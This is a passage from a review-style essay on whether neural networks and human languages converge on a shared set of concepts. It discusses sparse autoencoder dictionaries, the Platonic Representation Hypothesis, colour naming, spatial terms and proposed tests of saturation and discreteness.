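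One study compared dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 entries for the same layer of GPT-2. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such entries to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Most of the other entries were similar to ones the smaller dictionary already had, and some were finer versions of them.

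The shared-set claim predicts that one learner's dictionary will lack some of another's features or contain finer versions of them. But the same differences appear within one network when only the dictionary's size changes. If a large model's dictionary refines a small model's, the models' concepts may be nested, or the two dictionaries may suit different levels of detail. Researchers should at least repeat the comparison with dictionaries of several sizes.

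A third kind of difference, in how dictionaries divide up the same information, is harder to fit into the claim. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe a coloured shape by activating two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, can activate only "blue square", which is sparser. Both carry the same information about coloured shapes, so each dictionary as a whole determines the other. Yet two models described in these two ways could appear to have no entries in common.

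Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It described each direction with about four of 2,304 simpler components. The entry for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into components for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. The components explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Many of them resembled entries in smaller dictionaries.

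They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, though their results don't rule them out. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a theoretical analysis, dictionary learning can't avoid splitting hierarchies, so splitting doesn't show that the network itself lacks hierarchies. Sparse autoencoders are poor evidence for or against discreteness, because the method requires separate entries and partly determines how they split.

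### Models that have read the same text

Language models learn from much of the same web text, which would be a problem even with a perfect tool. Chaudhari and colleagues trained their two models on identical data, and Bayazit and colleagues compared training stages from single runs. The four models in SharedSAE come from different developers, but their training text probably overlaps heavily.

Ognev and colleagues checked whether their result depended on the educational web pages they had used to fit the dictionary. The median correlation fell from 0.785 to 0.72 on Wikipedia articles. They conclude that the sharing is a property of the models and not of the shared training text. The check supports a narrower conclusion, because it changed only the text used to test the dictionary. All four models had still learned from their original training data, which very likely included Wikipedia.

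A stronger test would attach a model trained on entirely separate text to the frozen dictionary, with an untrained network as a control. The control is needed because a network's activity reflects its input words even before training. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders fitted to randomly initialised language models produced entries with plausible explanations. If the separately trained model matched the dictionary's entries much better than the untrained network did, shared training text could not explain the agreement.

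## Do models agree on coarse categories, fine distinctions or both?

If one learner's concepts are a coarser version of another's, the two should agree down to some level of detail, below which only the second should make distinctions. Two learners that refine different branches of one structure, like the dog breeder and the cat breeder, should also agree on the broad categories. Most of the evidence about the level of detail at which real models agree comes from comparing image models with text models, and researchers have drawn several different conclusions from nearly the same models.

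### Neighbours in small and large collections

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each item, they measured how many of its ten nearest neighbours were the same in a vision model and a language model. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models.

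Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that some similarity scores rise by chance as networks get wider. Deeper networks also have an advantage, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when alignment was measured by CKA, which depends on all the similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by neighbour overlap. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the global layout or on exact distances.

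However, ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024 pictures, and in a collection that small, the nearest picture to a car may be the only other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, a car's nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, while its nearest neighbour in the language model might be a caption about the same make of car.

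When Koepke and colleagues instead kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. In large collections, overlap also fell much less for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models than for vision-language pairs. The researchers concluded that vision and language models share only coarse structure.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons confused whether a test is local or global with whether it uses distances. Its global test without distances compared models' minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Across 204 pairs of models, the overlap between trees generally grew with model size, as neighbour overlap did. The researchers then gave less credit for shared links whose lengths differed. When a 10% difference in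 length cut a link's credit to 0.39, about 39% of the neighbour score and 35% of the tree score remained. On this evidence, models share relations at both scales but agree much less on distances.

### Stronger and weaker tests

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain much of this dispute by ordering the tests by strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. If models must agree exactly, matching all the distances between items is a stronger test than matching each item's neighbours, because the distances determine the neighbours. The distance test is a refinement of the neighbour test, just as one set of concepts can be a refinement of another.

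Two models agree most strongly when they agree on all distances. Agreement on just the order of the distances, from shortest to longest, is weaker, and agreement on neighbours or on the spanning tree is weaker still. Neighbours and the spanning tree don't determine each other, so two models can agree on either one and disagree on the other.

Suppose one model places four items on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and another places them at 0, 1, 3 and 100. The six distances between items have the same order in both models, so the neighbours and the spanning trees match exactly. But the last item is 4 units from its nearest neighbour in the first model and 97 in the second. The two models therefore match on every test except those that compare the distances themselves.

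Under the platonic hypothesis, models agree at the top of this order, but the main evidence for it comes from near the bottom. Shi and colleagues also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can itself remove a trend. The CKA expected by chance is highest for layers that use many dimensions, and the correction subtracts roughly that highest level from the best match among all layers. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its sign after correction in all four families they tested.

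Global convergence therefore remains an open question. These trends are also fragile, since normalising the networks' activity differently reversed them in both CKA and neighbour overlap for one family.

Shi and colleagues reproduced the fall in neighbour overlap on another collection. The median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures. They attribute at least part of the fall to scale, because a picture's ten nearest neighbours are closer together in a larger collection. This seems more like a clarification than a rebuttal, because Koepke and colleagues also describe the test as becoming finer, and two models that agree over long distances but not short ones share only coarse structure.

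The objection to You and colleagues is more serious, because tree overlap mostly repeats the test of whether two models agree on each item's nearest neighbour. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that the vision and language trees shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues did not establish a trend with model size.

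Vision and language models disagree about which pairs of items are closer together, not just about the scale of the distances. Allowing any increasing function between the two sets of distances explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line did.

### People and vision models at three levels

In neighbour tests, "coarse" means only a large neighbourhood, because the tests don't use named categories. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, compared models with people at specific levels of abstraction by showing 473 people sets of three pictures and asking which was the odd one out. In some sets all three pictures came from different categories, in some two shared a category, and in some all three did. A model's odd one out was the picture left after pairing the two with the most similar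 representations. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time.

| Pictures | Models' agreement with people | Agreement among people | Models after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57% | 62% | 66–69% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | 89% | Up to 93% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 66% | 59–63% |

The models agreed with people most on comparisons at the boundaries between categories, and less on both broader and finer ones. One standard image classifier scored only 36% on the broadest comparisons. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits because their images had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Agreement therefore didn't show the steady rise with coarser categories that one might expect if models and people had simply refined the same tree to different depths.

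This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' result, because their neighbourhoods don't test relations between very different things. In a balanced collection with 1,000 classes, 1% of the pictures is equivalent to ten classes. Two models could agree on neighbourhoods of that size and still disagree about whether a lizard is more like a fish or a fern.

Human labels probably explain some of the agreement at category boundaries. The pictures and categories came from ImageNet, and several of the models had learned from ImageNet's labels. A model trained to write captions scored 70% at the boundaries, compared with 94% for the best classifier. The agreement at boundaries is therefore weak evidence that the environment alone determines the categories.

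Muttenthaler and colleagues began the retraining with SigLIP, a vision model that had learned to match pictures with text. They fitted an affine map from its representation to human judgements in an older data set, which raised agreement with those judgements from 44% to 62%, against a ceiling of 67%. They used the adjusted model to label ten million new sets of pictures, then trained other models on those labels. The retrained models could agree with people more often than people agreed with each other, because they matched the majority's answer more often than a single person did.

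An affine map can't add information, so SigLIP must already have contained much of what it needed to match people's judgements, as GPT-4o-mini must have before its extra training on human ratings. A model that fails a similarity test may therefore still represent the relevant distinction.

Systems that agree on the categories of clear pictures can still differ on difficult ones. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared how people and networks sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. It measured imbalances in their mistakes, such as taking dogs for cats more often than cats for dogs. People showed some imbalance in 71% of pairs of categories and networks in 54%, but the average imbalance within those pairs was 0.04 for people and 0.14 for networks. The networks' wrong answers tended to fall into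 a few categories.

Several of these networks were about as accurate as people, so overall accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The 71% and 54% figures need some caution because they count even slight imbalances, and so probably depend on the number of trials. Even so, people and networks seem to set the boundaries of broad categories differently, at least for distorted pictures.

### What lies below the shared level?

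If concepts are nested, we would expect two models to agree on coarse categories and disagree on fine distinctions, but other relations between the models can produce the same pattern. Suppose that pictures vary in three independent qualities, u, v and w, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives the approximate neighbour overlap for three pairs of models, ignoring edge effects.

| Model A | Model B | Ten neighbours among 1,024 | Ten neighbours among 15 million | Nearest 1% of 15 million |
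|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | u and v | 0.11 | 0.0009 | 0.11 |
| u and w | u and v | 0.09 | 0.0008 | 0.10 |
| u and v, mostly u | u and v, mostly v | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

In the first pair, A's neighbourhood is a thin strip of pictures with similar values of u, while B's is a disc. If the disc has radius r and contains a fraction k/n of the pictures, then πr² = k/n, and the fraction of members the two neighbourhoods share is about 2r. A larger collection makes the disc smaller, so the overlap shrinks. The same reasoning gives 16r/(3π) for the second pair. In the third, each model gives a different quality ten times the weight of the other, so the neighbourhoods are two crossed ellipses whose fractional overlap doesn't depend on their size.

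The first pair is nested and the second is cross-cutting, but their scores are almost the same. As the collection grows, both scores fall if the number of neighbours is fixed and stay stable if the neighbourhood is a fixed share of the collection, as Koepke and colleagues found for real models. A 64-fold larger collection would reduce both scores eightfold, which is comparable to the elevenfold fall Shi and colleagues measured. Neighbour overlap is symmetric, and for these pairs even measuring it at several scales doesn't distinguish nesting from cross-cutting.

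The third pair behaves differently, which suggests that vision and language models differ in more than how they weight the same qualities. Shi and colleagues conjecture that, in general, overlap falls towards zero when one model separates items that the other places arbitrarily close together. Two models would differ in this way if either lacked a distinction that the other makes.

Captions omit much of what a picture shows, so the language model might have only a coarser version of the vision model's structure. Koepke and colleagues tested this by giving language models much longer descriptions of ImageNet pictures. Agreement with vision models rose until the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models. Different language models still arranged the pictures within a class in closely matching ways, with correlations of 0.94 to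 0.98. They evidently had fine structure of their own, which counts against the simplest version of nesting.

It is less clear that vision and language models disagree most about fine distinctions. Within a class, the correlation between vision and language models was 77–85% of the level for two vision models. For the average positions of whole classes, it was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. So the shortfall was about the same at both levels. It was much larger when Koepke and colleagues compared all the individual pictures at once, where agreement was only 51–58% of the level for vision models. Only about one pair of pictures in a thousand comes from the same class, so disagreement about the order within classes can't directly explain this larger shortfall. The cause may be how individual pictures vary around their class's average, which also affects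 their distances from pictures in other classes.

These correlations depend on how much weight each model gives to each quality, so they can't show that either model lacks a distinction. Agreement also doesn't show what the models represent. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply an old problem from the philosophy of mind to these results. If an internal state responds to dogs and also to horses in poor light, its correlation with dogs isn't enough to show whether it represents dogs. Like Kriegeskorte and Douglas, Landau and Keren argue that what a state represents also depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

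## Do human languages choose from one set of categories?

Languages provide much older evidence than neural networks do. Each community uses its own words to categorise the same world, and researchers can ask speakers what they would call a colour chip or a jar. All the speakers have much the same eyes and brains, so agreement between languages may reflect human biology rather than the environment. Differences between languages are harder to dismiss because they arise despite this shared biology.

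People can also distinguish things that they describe with the same word. English speakers say a ring is "on" a finger whether it fits tightly or loosely, but they can tell the difference. The words of two languages may therefore group things in ways that only partly overlap, even if their speakers can distinguish exactly the same things.

### A fixed list of colours

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed something very close to the shared-set claim. *Resolving the question of color naming universals* (Kay and Regier, 2003) describes their proposal as "a total universal inventory of exactly 11 basic color categories" from which every language draws its basic colour terms. Berlin and Kay also proposed that languages add these categories in a set order, starting with dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue, and finally brown, purple, pink, orange and grey.

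On this view, a language with few color terms usually has broader categories. If it has no word for blue, an older term usually covers blue things until a new term divides that category. Larger vocabularies should therefore subdivide the categories of smaller ones, and in some places they do. Most small-scale societies in later surveys had a single term for green and blue, which English separates.

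Berlin and Kay's evidence was thin. They had data from 20 languages, 17 of them written languages of industrial societies. For most languages they tested only one speaker, who lived in the San Francisco area and also knew English. In response to these problems, researchers for the World Color Survey visited speakers of 110 unwritten languages, about 24 per language, and asked them to name the colours of 330 chips.

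Kay and Regier used these data for the first objective test. They placed each colour term at the average position of its chips in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look. They measured how close each term was to the nearest term in every other language. For comparison, they made 1,000 artificial data sets by rotating each language's terms around the colour circle by a random angle. This preserves the spacing within a language but destroys any alignment between languages. The real terms were more tightly clustered across languages than those in any of the artificial sets.

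An average of 153 speakers' category centres fell on each of the 11 chips at the centres of the English colour terms, compared with 61 on each of the other chips. This is strong evidence against the view that languages divide colours arbitrarily. But the clusters don't establish a universal list of 11 categories or show where the boundaries between categories are. *Misconceptions about colour categories*, a critical review, rejects the idea that all languages develop through a fixed sequence ending with the English terms.

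### Similar categories without a list

Languages could also develop similar categories because their speakers face the same problem. *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space* (Regier, Kay and Khetarpal, 2007) proposes that colour vocabularies divide colour space in near-optimal ways. The space is irregular because human vision gives yellows and reds a wider range of saturation than blues and greens, so some divisions fit it better than others.

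*Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* (Jraissati and Douven, 2017) explains the method. A partition's score is the sum of the similarities between all pairs of color chips in the same category and the dissimilarities between all pairs in different categories. The similarity of two chips at distance d is exp(−0.001d²), which falls to one half at about 26 units. A computer started from random partitions and repeatedly moved chips to whichever category raised the score most. The highest-scoring partitions into three, four, five and six categories closely resembled the color vocabularies of real languages.

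Jraissati and Douven extended the search to 11 categories and compared the result with French. The computed partition had no red category and split the French "rouge" between orange and a dark purple. It also had separate categories for cyan and teal, which French lacks. Results for seven to ten categories were mixed. Even with three categories, their searches found a partition with yellow-green more often than one with red, and its score was only slightly lower. Several quite different partitions can therefore be nearly optimal, and something besides this score must influence the larger vocabularies.

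Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, developed a more general account. A speaker has a colour in mind, though only roughly, so the model represents the speaker's meaning M as a bell-shaped cloud of similar colours. The speaker chooses a word W, from which the listener tries to reconstruct the cloud. The vocabulary's complexity is I(M;W), the information that words carry about speakers' meanings, and its accuracy is I(W;U), the information that they carry about the colour U itself. An efficient vocabulary minimises

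I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

where β sets how much accuracy is worth. One word for every colour has no complexity and no accuracy, while a separate word for each chip has the most of both.

They found that the languages were on average 0.18 bits from the theoretical optimum, compared with 0.70 under an earlier measure of efficiency. To check that the test wasn't too easy, they rotated each language's categories around the colour circle in 39 ways. The real categories were more efficient than all 39 variants in 93% of languages, and than most of them in the other 7%.

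This outcome doesn't require a list of colours. If communities see colours the same way and need to talk about similar ones, they share a best vocabulary for each value of β, and languages that settle near it will resemble each other. As β rises, new categories appear at certain values, roughly in Berlin and Kay's order. Between those values, boundaries shift gradually and speakers come to agree more on the newest terms. For example, Agarabi in Papua New Guinea and Dyimini in Ivory Coast have similar sets of six main categories, but the blue category is much better established in Dyimini.

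This account limits the set of likely vocabularies, because a single number, β, determines most of their structure. But the set isn't sparse, since small changes in β produce nearly identical vocabularies. The set also depends on the learner as well as the environment. The distances between colours come from human vision, so a learner with different eyes would have a different set of efficient vocabularies.

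The predicted categories also depend on how often people need to mention each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated this from the naming data and tested the estimate on held-out languages. When they assumed instead that people mention all colours equally often, the mismatch between real and predicted categories rose from 0.18 to 0.39, on a scale where 0 means identical. Twomey, Roberts and colleagues inferred these needs for 130 languages and found that demand for some regions of colour space was up to 30 times as high as for others. The efficiency account therefore explains the broad patterns that languages share more convincingly than it predicts their exact categories. It also wrongly predicts a yellow category at the earliest stage, where real languages have black, white and red.

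Learners can at least reach efficient vocabularies without being given one. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, had neural networks learn colour words from one another and use them to communicate. The networks converged on efficient systems similar to human ones. Neither learning nor communication alone produced this result as clearly.

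### A boundary inside English green

Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has five basic colour terms. "Nol" covers most of what English speakers call green and blue, and "wor" covers yellow and parts of orange and green. The boundary between them falls inside English green, so neither language's terms can be formed by merging the other's. *Color categories are not universal* (Roberson, Davies and Davidoff, 2000) presented Berinmo as evidence against universal categories.

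Suppose, as a simplification, that yellow, green and blue are equally common and that the Berinmo boundary divides the greens in half. The English word for a colour then leaves 0.33 bits of uncertainty about the Berinmo word, and the Berinmo word leaves 0.92 bits about the English one. The best two-way and three-way splits of a uniform quantity give the same figures, so the mismatch could arise just because one language has more terms than the other.

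Regier, Kay and Cook reply in *Universal Foci and Varying Boundaries in Linguistic Color Categories* (2005) that languages share the best examples of their colour categories, even if they don't share boundaries. In the World Color Survey, people's choices of the best example of each colour term clustered near English white, black, red, green, yellow and blue. These choices were also about 12% closer to Berlin and Kay's data than the centres of the categories were, which is hard to explain if a best example is just the middle of a category.

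They modelled each language as using a subset of the six best examples, with every other chip assigned to the example that influenced it most. The model assigned 90% of chips to the correct term when given Berinmo's own best examples, and 84% when given the worldwide ones. They acknowledge that a reasonable fit may be unsurprising, because they fitted the model's five adjustable widths to the Berinmo data. The similarity between Berinmo's boundaries and those of Yaminahua, a language of Peru, is more telling.

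This reply supports a shared set of best examples, but not a shared set of categories. Suppose one language has best examples at 0, 4 and 10 on a line, and another has them only at 0 and 10. If each point belongs to the nearest example, the first language has boundaries at 2 and 7, while the second has one at 5, which splits the first language's middle category. So dropping one example from a shared list can produce categories that don't nest.

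Roberson and colleagues also tested memory. Berinmo speakers were better at recognising a colour they had just seen when the alternative was across a Berinmo colour boundary, but not when it was across an English one. English speakers showed the reverse pattern. This suggests that colour vocabulary affects memory as well as naming, though not that Berinmo speakers can't see the difference between green and blue.

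People may remember a colour partly by remembering its name. Cibelli, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Within-category color discrimination across languages, Study 3*, simulated this kind of process for English, Berinmo and Himba, the language of a Namibian people, with a model that uses native-language categories to help reconstruct colours. *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison* (2025) raises the same concern about memory tests and uses visual search instead to compare English and Himba speakers. Kay and Regier (2007), in *Color naming universals*, argue that the debate has confused whether colour naming is a local convention with whether it affects how people think about colour. Naming could affect how people think about colour even if it is largely not a local convention.

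### Tight fit, "in" and "on"

English uses "in" for putting an apple in a bowl and "on" for putting a cup on a table. The Korean verb "kkita" covers both kinds of placement when things fit together tightly, such as a peg in a hole or a ring on a pole. Korean has other verbs for loose relations, including "nehta" for putting something loosely into a container and "nohta" for putting it loosely on a surface.

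The table compares simplified versions of these vocabularies, assuming that tight and loose fits are equally common both in containers and on surfaces. The colour rows use the same assumptions as the Berinmo example.

| English terms | Other language's terms | Bits left about the other term, given the English one | Bits left about the English term, given the other | Common information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
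| Yellow, green, blue | Yellow, green-or-blue | 0 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Yellow, green, blue | Wor, nol (Berinmo) | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0 |
| In, on | Kkita, nehta, nohta (Korean) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Colour terms therefore nest in some pairs of languages and cross-cut in others, while the Korean and English spatial terms clearly cross-cut. Berinmo and English colour terms cross-cut because they divide one continuous range at different points, whereas the Korean and English spatial terms do so because they give priority to different properties of an event.

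Children learn their own language's spatial categories early. Choi, McDonough and colleagues (1999), in *Early Sensitivity to Language-Specific Spatial Categories in English and Korean*, showed pairs of scenes to 20 children learning English and 10 learning Korean, all between 18 and 23 months old. The researchers tested the children's understanding of "in" or "kkita" by measuring where they looked, and found that they were already sensitive to the distinction that word makes in their language.

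Even younger children seem to notice both properties. *Understanding spatial relations* (McDonough, Choi and Mandler, 2003) used a similar test with infants aged 9 to 14 months. The infants distinguished tight containment from loose support, a distinction that English and Korean both mark with different words. They also distinguished tight from loose containment, which English groups together under "in". English-speaking adults given the same kind of test tended not to respond to that second contrast. Adults can still notice a tight fit when it matters, so they have probably just learned to pay less attention to it.

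Yun and Choi (2018), in *Spatial Semantics, Cognition, and Their Interaction*, conclude that both languages draw on a common set of spatial features and each emphasises a subset. This is the shared-set claim applied to features instead of words. One can construct such a set after the fact for any two vocabularies, but the infant study makes the conclusion more credible because it tested for the distinctions in children too young to have learned the words.

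However, "kkita" may not correspond to a simple feature. Chang, Choi and Ko showed Korean-speaking adults and children aged three to six scenes that varied in both the objects and the visual signs of fit, and asked them to describe each scene. Both groups chose their words largely according to how the objects usually fit together, and this tendency increased with age. For instance, rings tend to fit tightly on fingers, so people favoured the tight-fit term for that pair. The concept behind the word seems to include knowledge about particular objects, which is missing from a two-by-two grid that sorts scenes only by tight or loose and in or on.

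### Different names, similar judgements

Languages differ in how they group household objects under names, and these differences are hard to explain by what people perceive. English, for example, separates seats for one person (chairs) from seats for several (sofas), while Chinese separates hard seats from upholstered ones. *The Relation of Similarity to Naming* compares how Chinese and English speakers named 60 common containers, such as bottles and jars, and how similar they found them. The two groups drew the boundaries between names differently but largely agreed about which containers were alike.

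In 1999 Barbara Malt and colleagues reported the same separation between naming and sorting for speakers of English, Chinese and Spanish. Ameel, Storms and colleagues then replicated it in Belgium with people who spoke only Dutch or only French. Speakers of different languages therefore seem to agree in their similarity judgements even when their vocabularies differ quite a lot. Someone who compared only the words would overestimate how much the speakers' concepts differed.

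The same evidence limits what we can infer from words about a shared set. If people learn container names partly as conventions, cross-cutting names are weak evidence of rival concepts, and nested names would also be weak evidence of nested concepts. Similarity judgements are a better guide, although two groups' averages can agree even when individuals disagree a good deal.

*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applies the compression account to these domains. In 1984, Brown proposed an order in which languages develop animal categories, and a series of increasingly complex efficient vocabularies reproduced aspects of that order. Nesting may well be most common among animal names, because many kinds of animal are clearly separated, whereas containers can vary gradually in size and shape.

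### One word, many versions

Speakers of one language can also mean different things by the same word. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States about either animals or politicians. Each participant answered 36 questions about one target word, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. They answered every question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time.

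Marti and colleagues used a statistical model to group people who gave similar answers. The model favoured fewer groups but could add more when inconsistency alone didn't explain the differences. It found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 versions of each politician concept. Two randomly chosen people had a 14% to 70% chance of sharing a version of an animal concept and a 13% to 33% chance of sharing a version of a politician concept. Using a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, the researchers estimated totals of up to about 50 versions in the wider population.

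In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether features such as "smart" or "majestic" applied to the same animals and politicians. Their judgments produced 6 to 11 versions for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians, so the result doesn't depend on one type of question. Marti and colleagues point out that participants may also have understood the feature words differently.

These versions need not be rival concepts in the sense of the partition test. Two people could agree about which birds are finches but disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, perhaps because one thinks of size and the other of ancestry. The count also doesn't show that the versions are discrete, because the model would sort people into groups even if they varied smoothly in how much weight they gave to ancestry.

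Marti and colleagues state that two random people agreed on 50% of answers on average, and on as few as 33% for some words. The 33% is puzzling because every question had only two possible answers, so at least about half of all pairs of people must agree on each one. The figure must come from a stricter measure than simple agreement, so it doesn't mean that people disagreed two-thirds of the time.

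Speakers can vary even more in how they name colours. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) reports that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, left many colours unnamed and agreed little on names for most of the others. Even so, individuals' use of colour terms showed early forms of the categories that are common in other languages, and the community as a whole had more of these categories than most of its members did.

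People seem largely unaware of such differences. Marti and colleagues' participants typically expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without conceptual agreement, which may be why they seldom notice these differences.

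## What evidence would separate a shared set from rival concepts?

Comparing one pair of learners or languages can rarely settle the question, because both views allow some concepts to match, some to nest inside others and some to overlap only partly. If two learners have little in common, they may have learned different parts of a single set, or there may be no such set. The two views' predictions differ more clearly when researchers compare many learners, look for gaps between their concepts, or teach one learner what another already knows.

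If the shared set is limited and sparse, new concepts should eventually stop appearing as more learners are added, and the concepts found should cluster. A general learner that lacks a member of the set should learn it quickly once it has the right experience (sub-claim 1c). The only concepts two learners cannot translate should be members of the set that one of them lacks entirely. If there is no limit to rival concepts, new goals and designs should keep producing new ones, and another learner's concept should be no easier to acquire than an arbitrary one.

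| Test | Measurement | Control | Result against a shared set | Result against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Distinct concepts in the pool as the group grows | Retrained copies of one learner | Growth in proportion to the number of learners | A plateau far below a full description, despite very different goals |
| Discreteness | Similarities between all pairs of concepts | The same tool on artificial data, with and without a planted list | A smooth spread with many blends | Tight clusters with wide gaps |
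| Acquisition | Examples needed to learn another's concept | An arbitrary concept of equal complexity | No advantage over the arbitrary concept | A large advantage, even when the learners' goals differ |
| Residue | What the best limited map misses in each direction | Maps between retrained copies | Leftovers on both sides that match nothing on a list fixed in advance | Leftovers on one side only, or single items from the list |

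### Saturation

Suppose again that there are 10,000 natural abstractions and that each learner has a random 100 of them. Ten learners would have about 956 different concepts between them, compared with 1,000 if no two learners shared one. The difference is hard to see until the group is much larger. With 100 learners, the totals would be about 6,340 and 10,000.

Concepts that recur across learners are an earlier signal. Ten learners form 45 pairs, and if they draw on a shared set, each pair should have one concept in common on average. That gives about 45 matches, compared with few or none under unlimited rivalry. In practice, some concepts are much rarer than others, and rare ones will keep turning up long after the common ones have all been found. A curve that slows without levelling off is therefore ambiguous.

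Researchers need to compare the growth in concepts from adding new learners with the growth from adding copies of an old one, because the tools for finding concepts produce new ones even when the network stays the same. In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, about 10% of the 16,384 entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. The tenth dictionary fitted to that one network should therefore still add more than 800 entries that the first nine lacked. With longer training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable entries, but they reconstructed the network's activity less accurately.

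Saturation occurs in a toy case. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) compares pairs of tiny networks that have to store 64 known features. Two networks with 8 units and different random starts seemed to have few features in common, while two with 32 units each stored nearly all 64. The small networks differed because they lacked room, not because they had rival concepts. But the researchers supplied the list of 64 features, so the pool could not have grown beyond it.

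### Discreteness

Chan and colleagues noted in 2023 that no theorem yet showed natural abstractions to be discrete. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a result of this kind in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, under strong assumptions. They assume that a network represents each text as a sum of at most K features from a dictionary of M, and show that no other dictionary can describe every text exactly with fewer features per text. A dictionary with fewer than M entries needs at least 2K features for some texts.

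Their example is someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, this person would need a second word meaning "without the pavement", which cancels the benefit of using one word instead of two.

The theorem requires features to occur in all combinations and with freely varying strengths. Otherwise, a dictionary of combinations such as "blue square" can need fewer active entries than one of separate colours and shapes. The theorem, like the general argument from sparsity, is also of little help with quantities that are always present, such as a gear's velocity and temperature.

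Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, networks that turn text into a list of numbers. About 70% of the entries in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. This result favors discreteness more than the earlier findings on feature splitting did. In one case, an entry for words beginning with "a" split in medium-sized dictionaries and reappeared in the largest. This splitting disappeared when they let smaller dictionaries use as many active entries as the largest ones, so some splitting may result from too tight a limit on active entries.

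They also fitted dictionaries to different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the entries matched across collections, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. However, each comparison used a single embedding model, so the result shows that one model's features are fairly stable across texts, but not that models with different training would develop the same features.

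Both of these studies also count two directions as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which is too lenient to exclude blends. If a network represents velocity ω and temperature T in perpendicular directions, the direction for ω + T has a similarity of 0.707 to each, so the blend would count as a match for both. Testing sub-claim 1b requires looking at the whole distribution of similarities to see whether there is a gap between near-copies and unrelated concepts.

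The tools can also fail to recover a discrete set that exists. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 80 of them in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. Their autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but the other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 25%, even though they were just as discrete. A smooth spread therefore counts against a shared set only if the same tool can recover a list planted under similar conditions. In another control, most of the stable features disappeared when the researchers replaced trained GPT-2 with a randomly initialised copy, so the method alone doesn't create them.

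*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that small transformers and recurrent networks, trained to predict sequences with known components, both separated those components in their internal activity. This supports discreteness at the level of whole factors. But the transformers tended to separate the components early in training even when doing so made their predictions worse. That tendency must come partly from the learner, so the agreement between architectures isn't purely evidence about the world.

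### Acquisition

To test whether machines pick up each other's concepts as easily as people pick up "snow", researchers need an arbitrary concept for comparison that is just as short to describe. On the pixel board, "alternate columns" would be a fairer comparison for the top half than 18 squares picked at random, which take much longer to describe.

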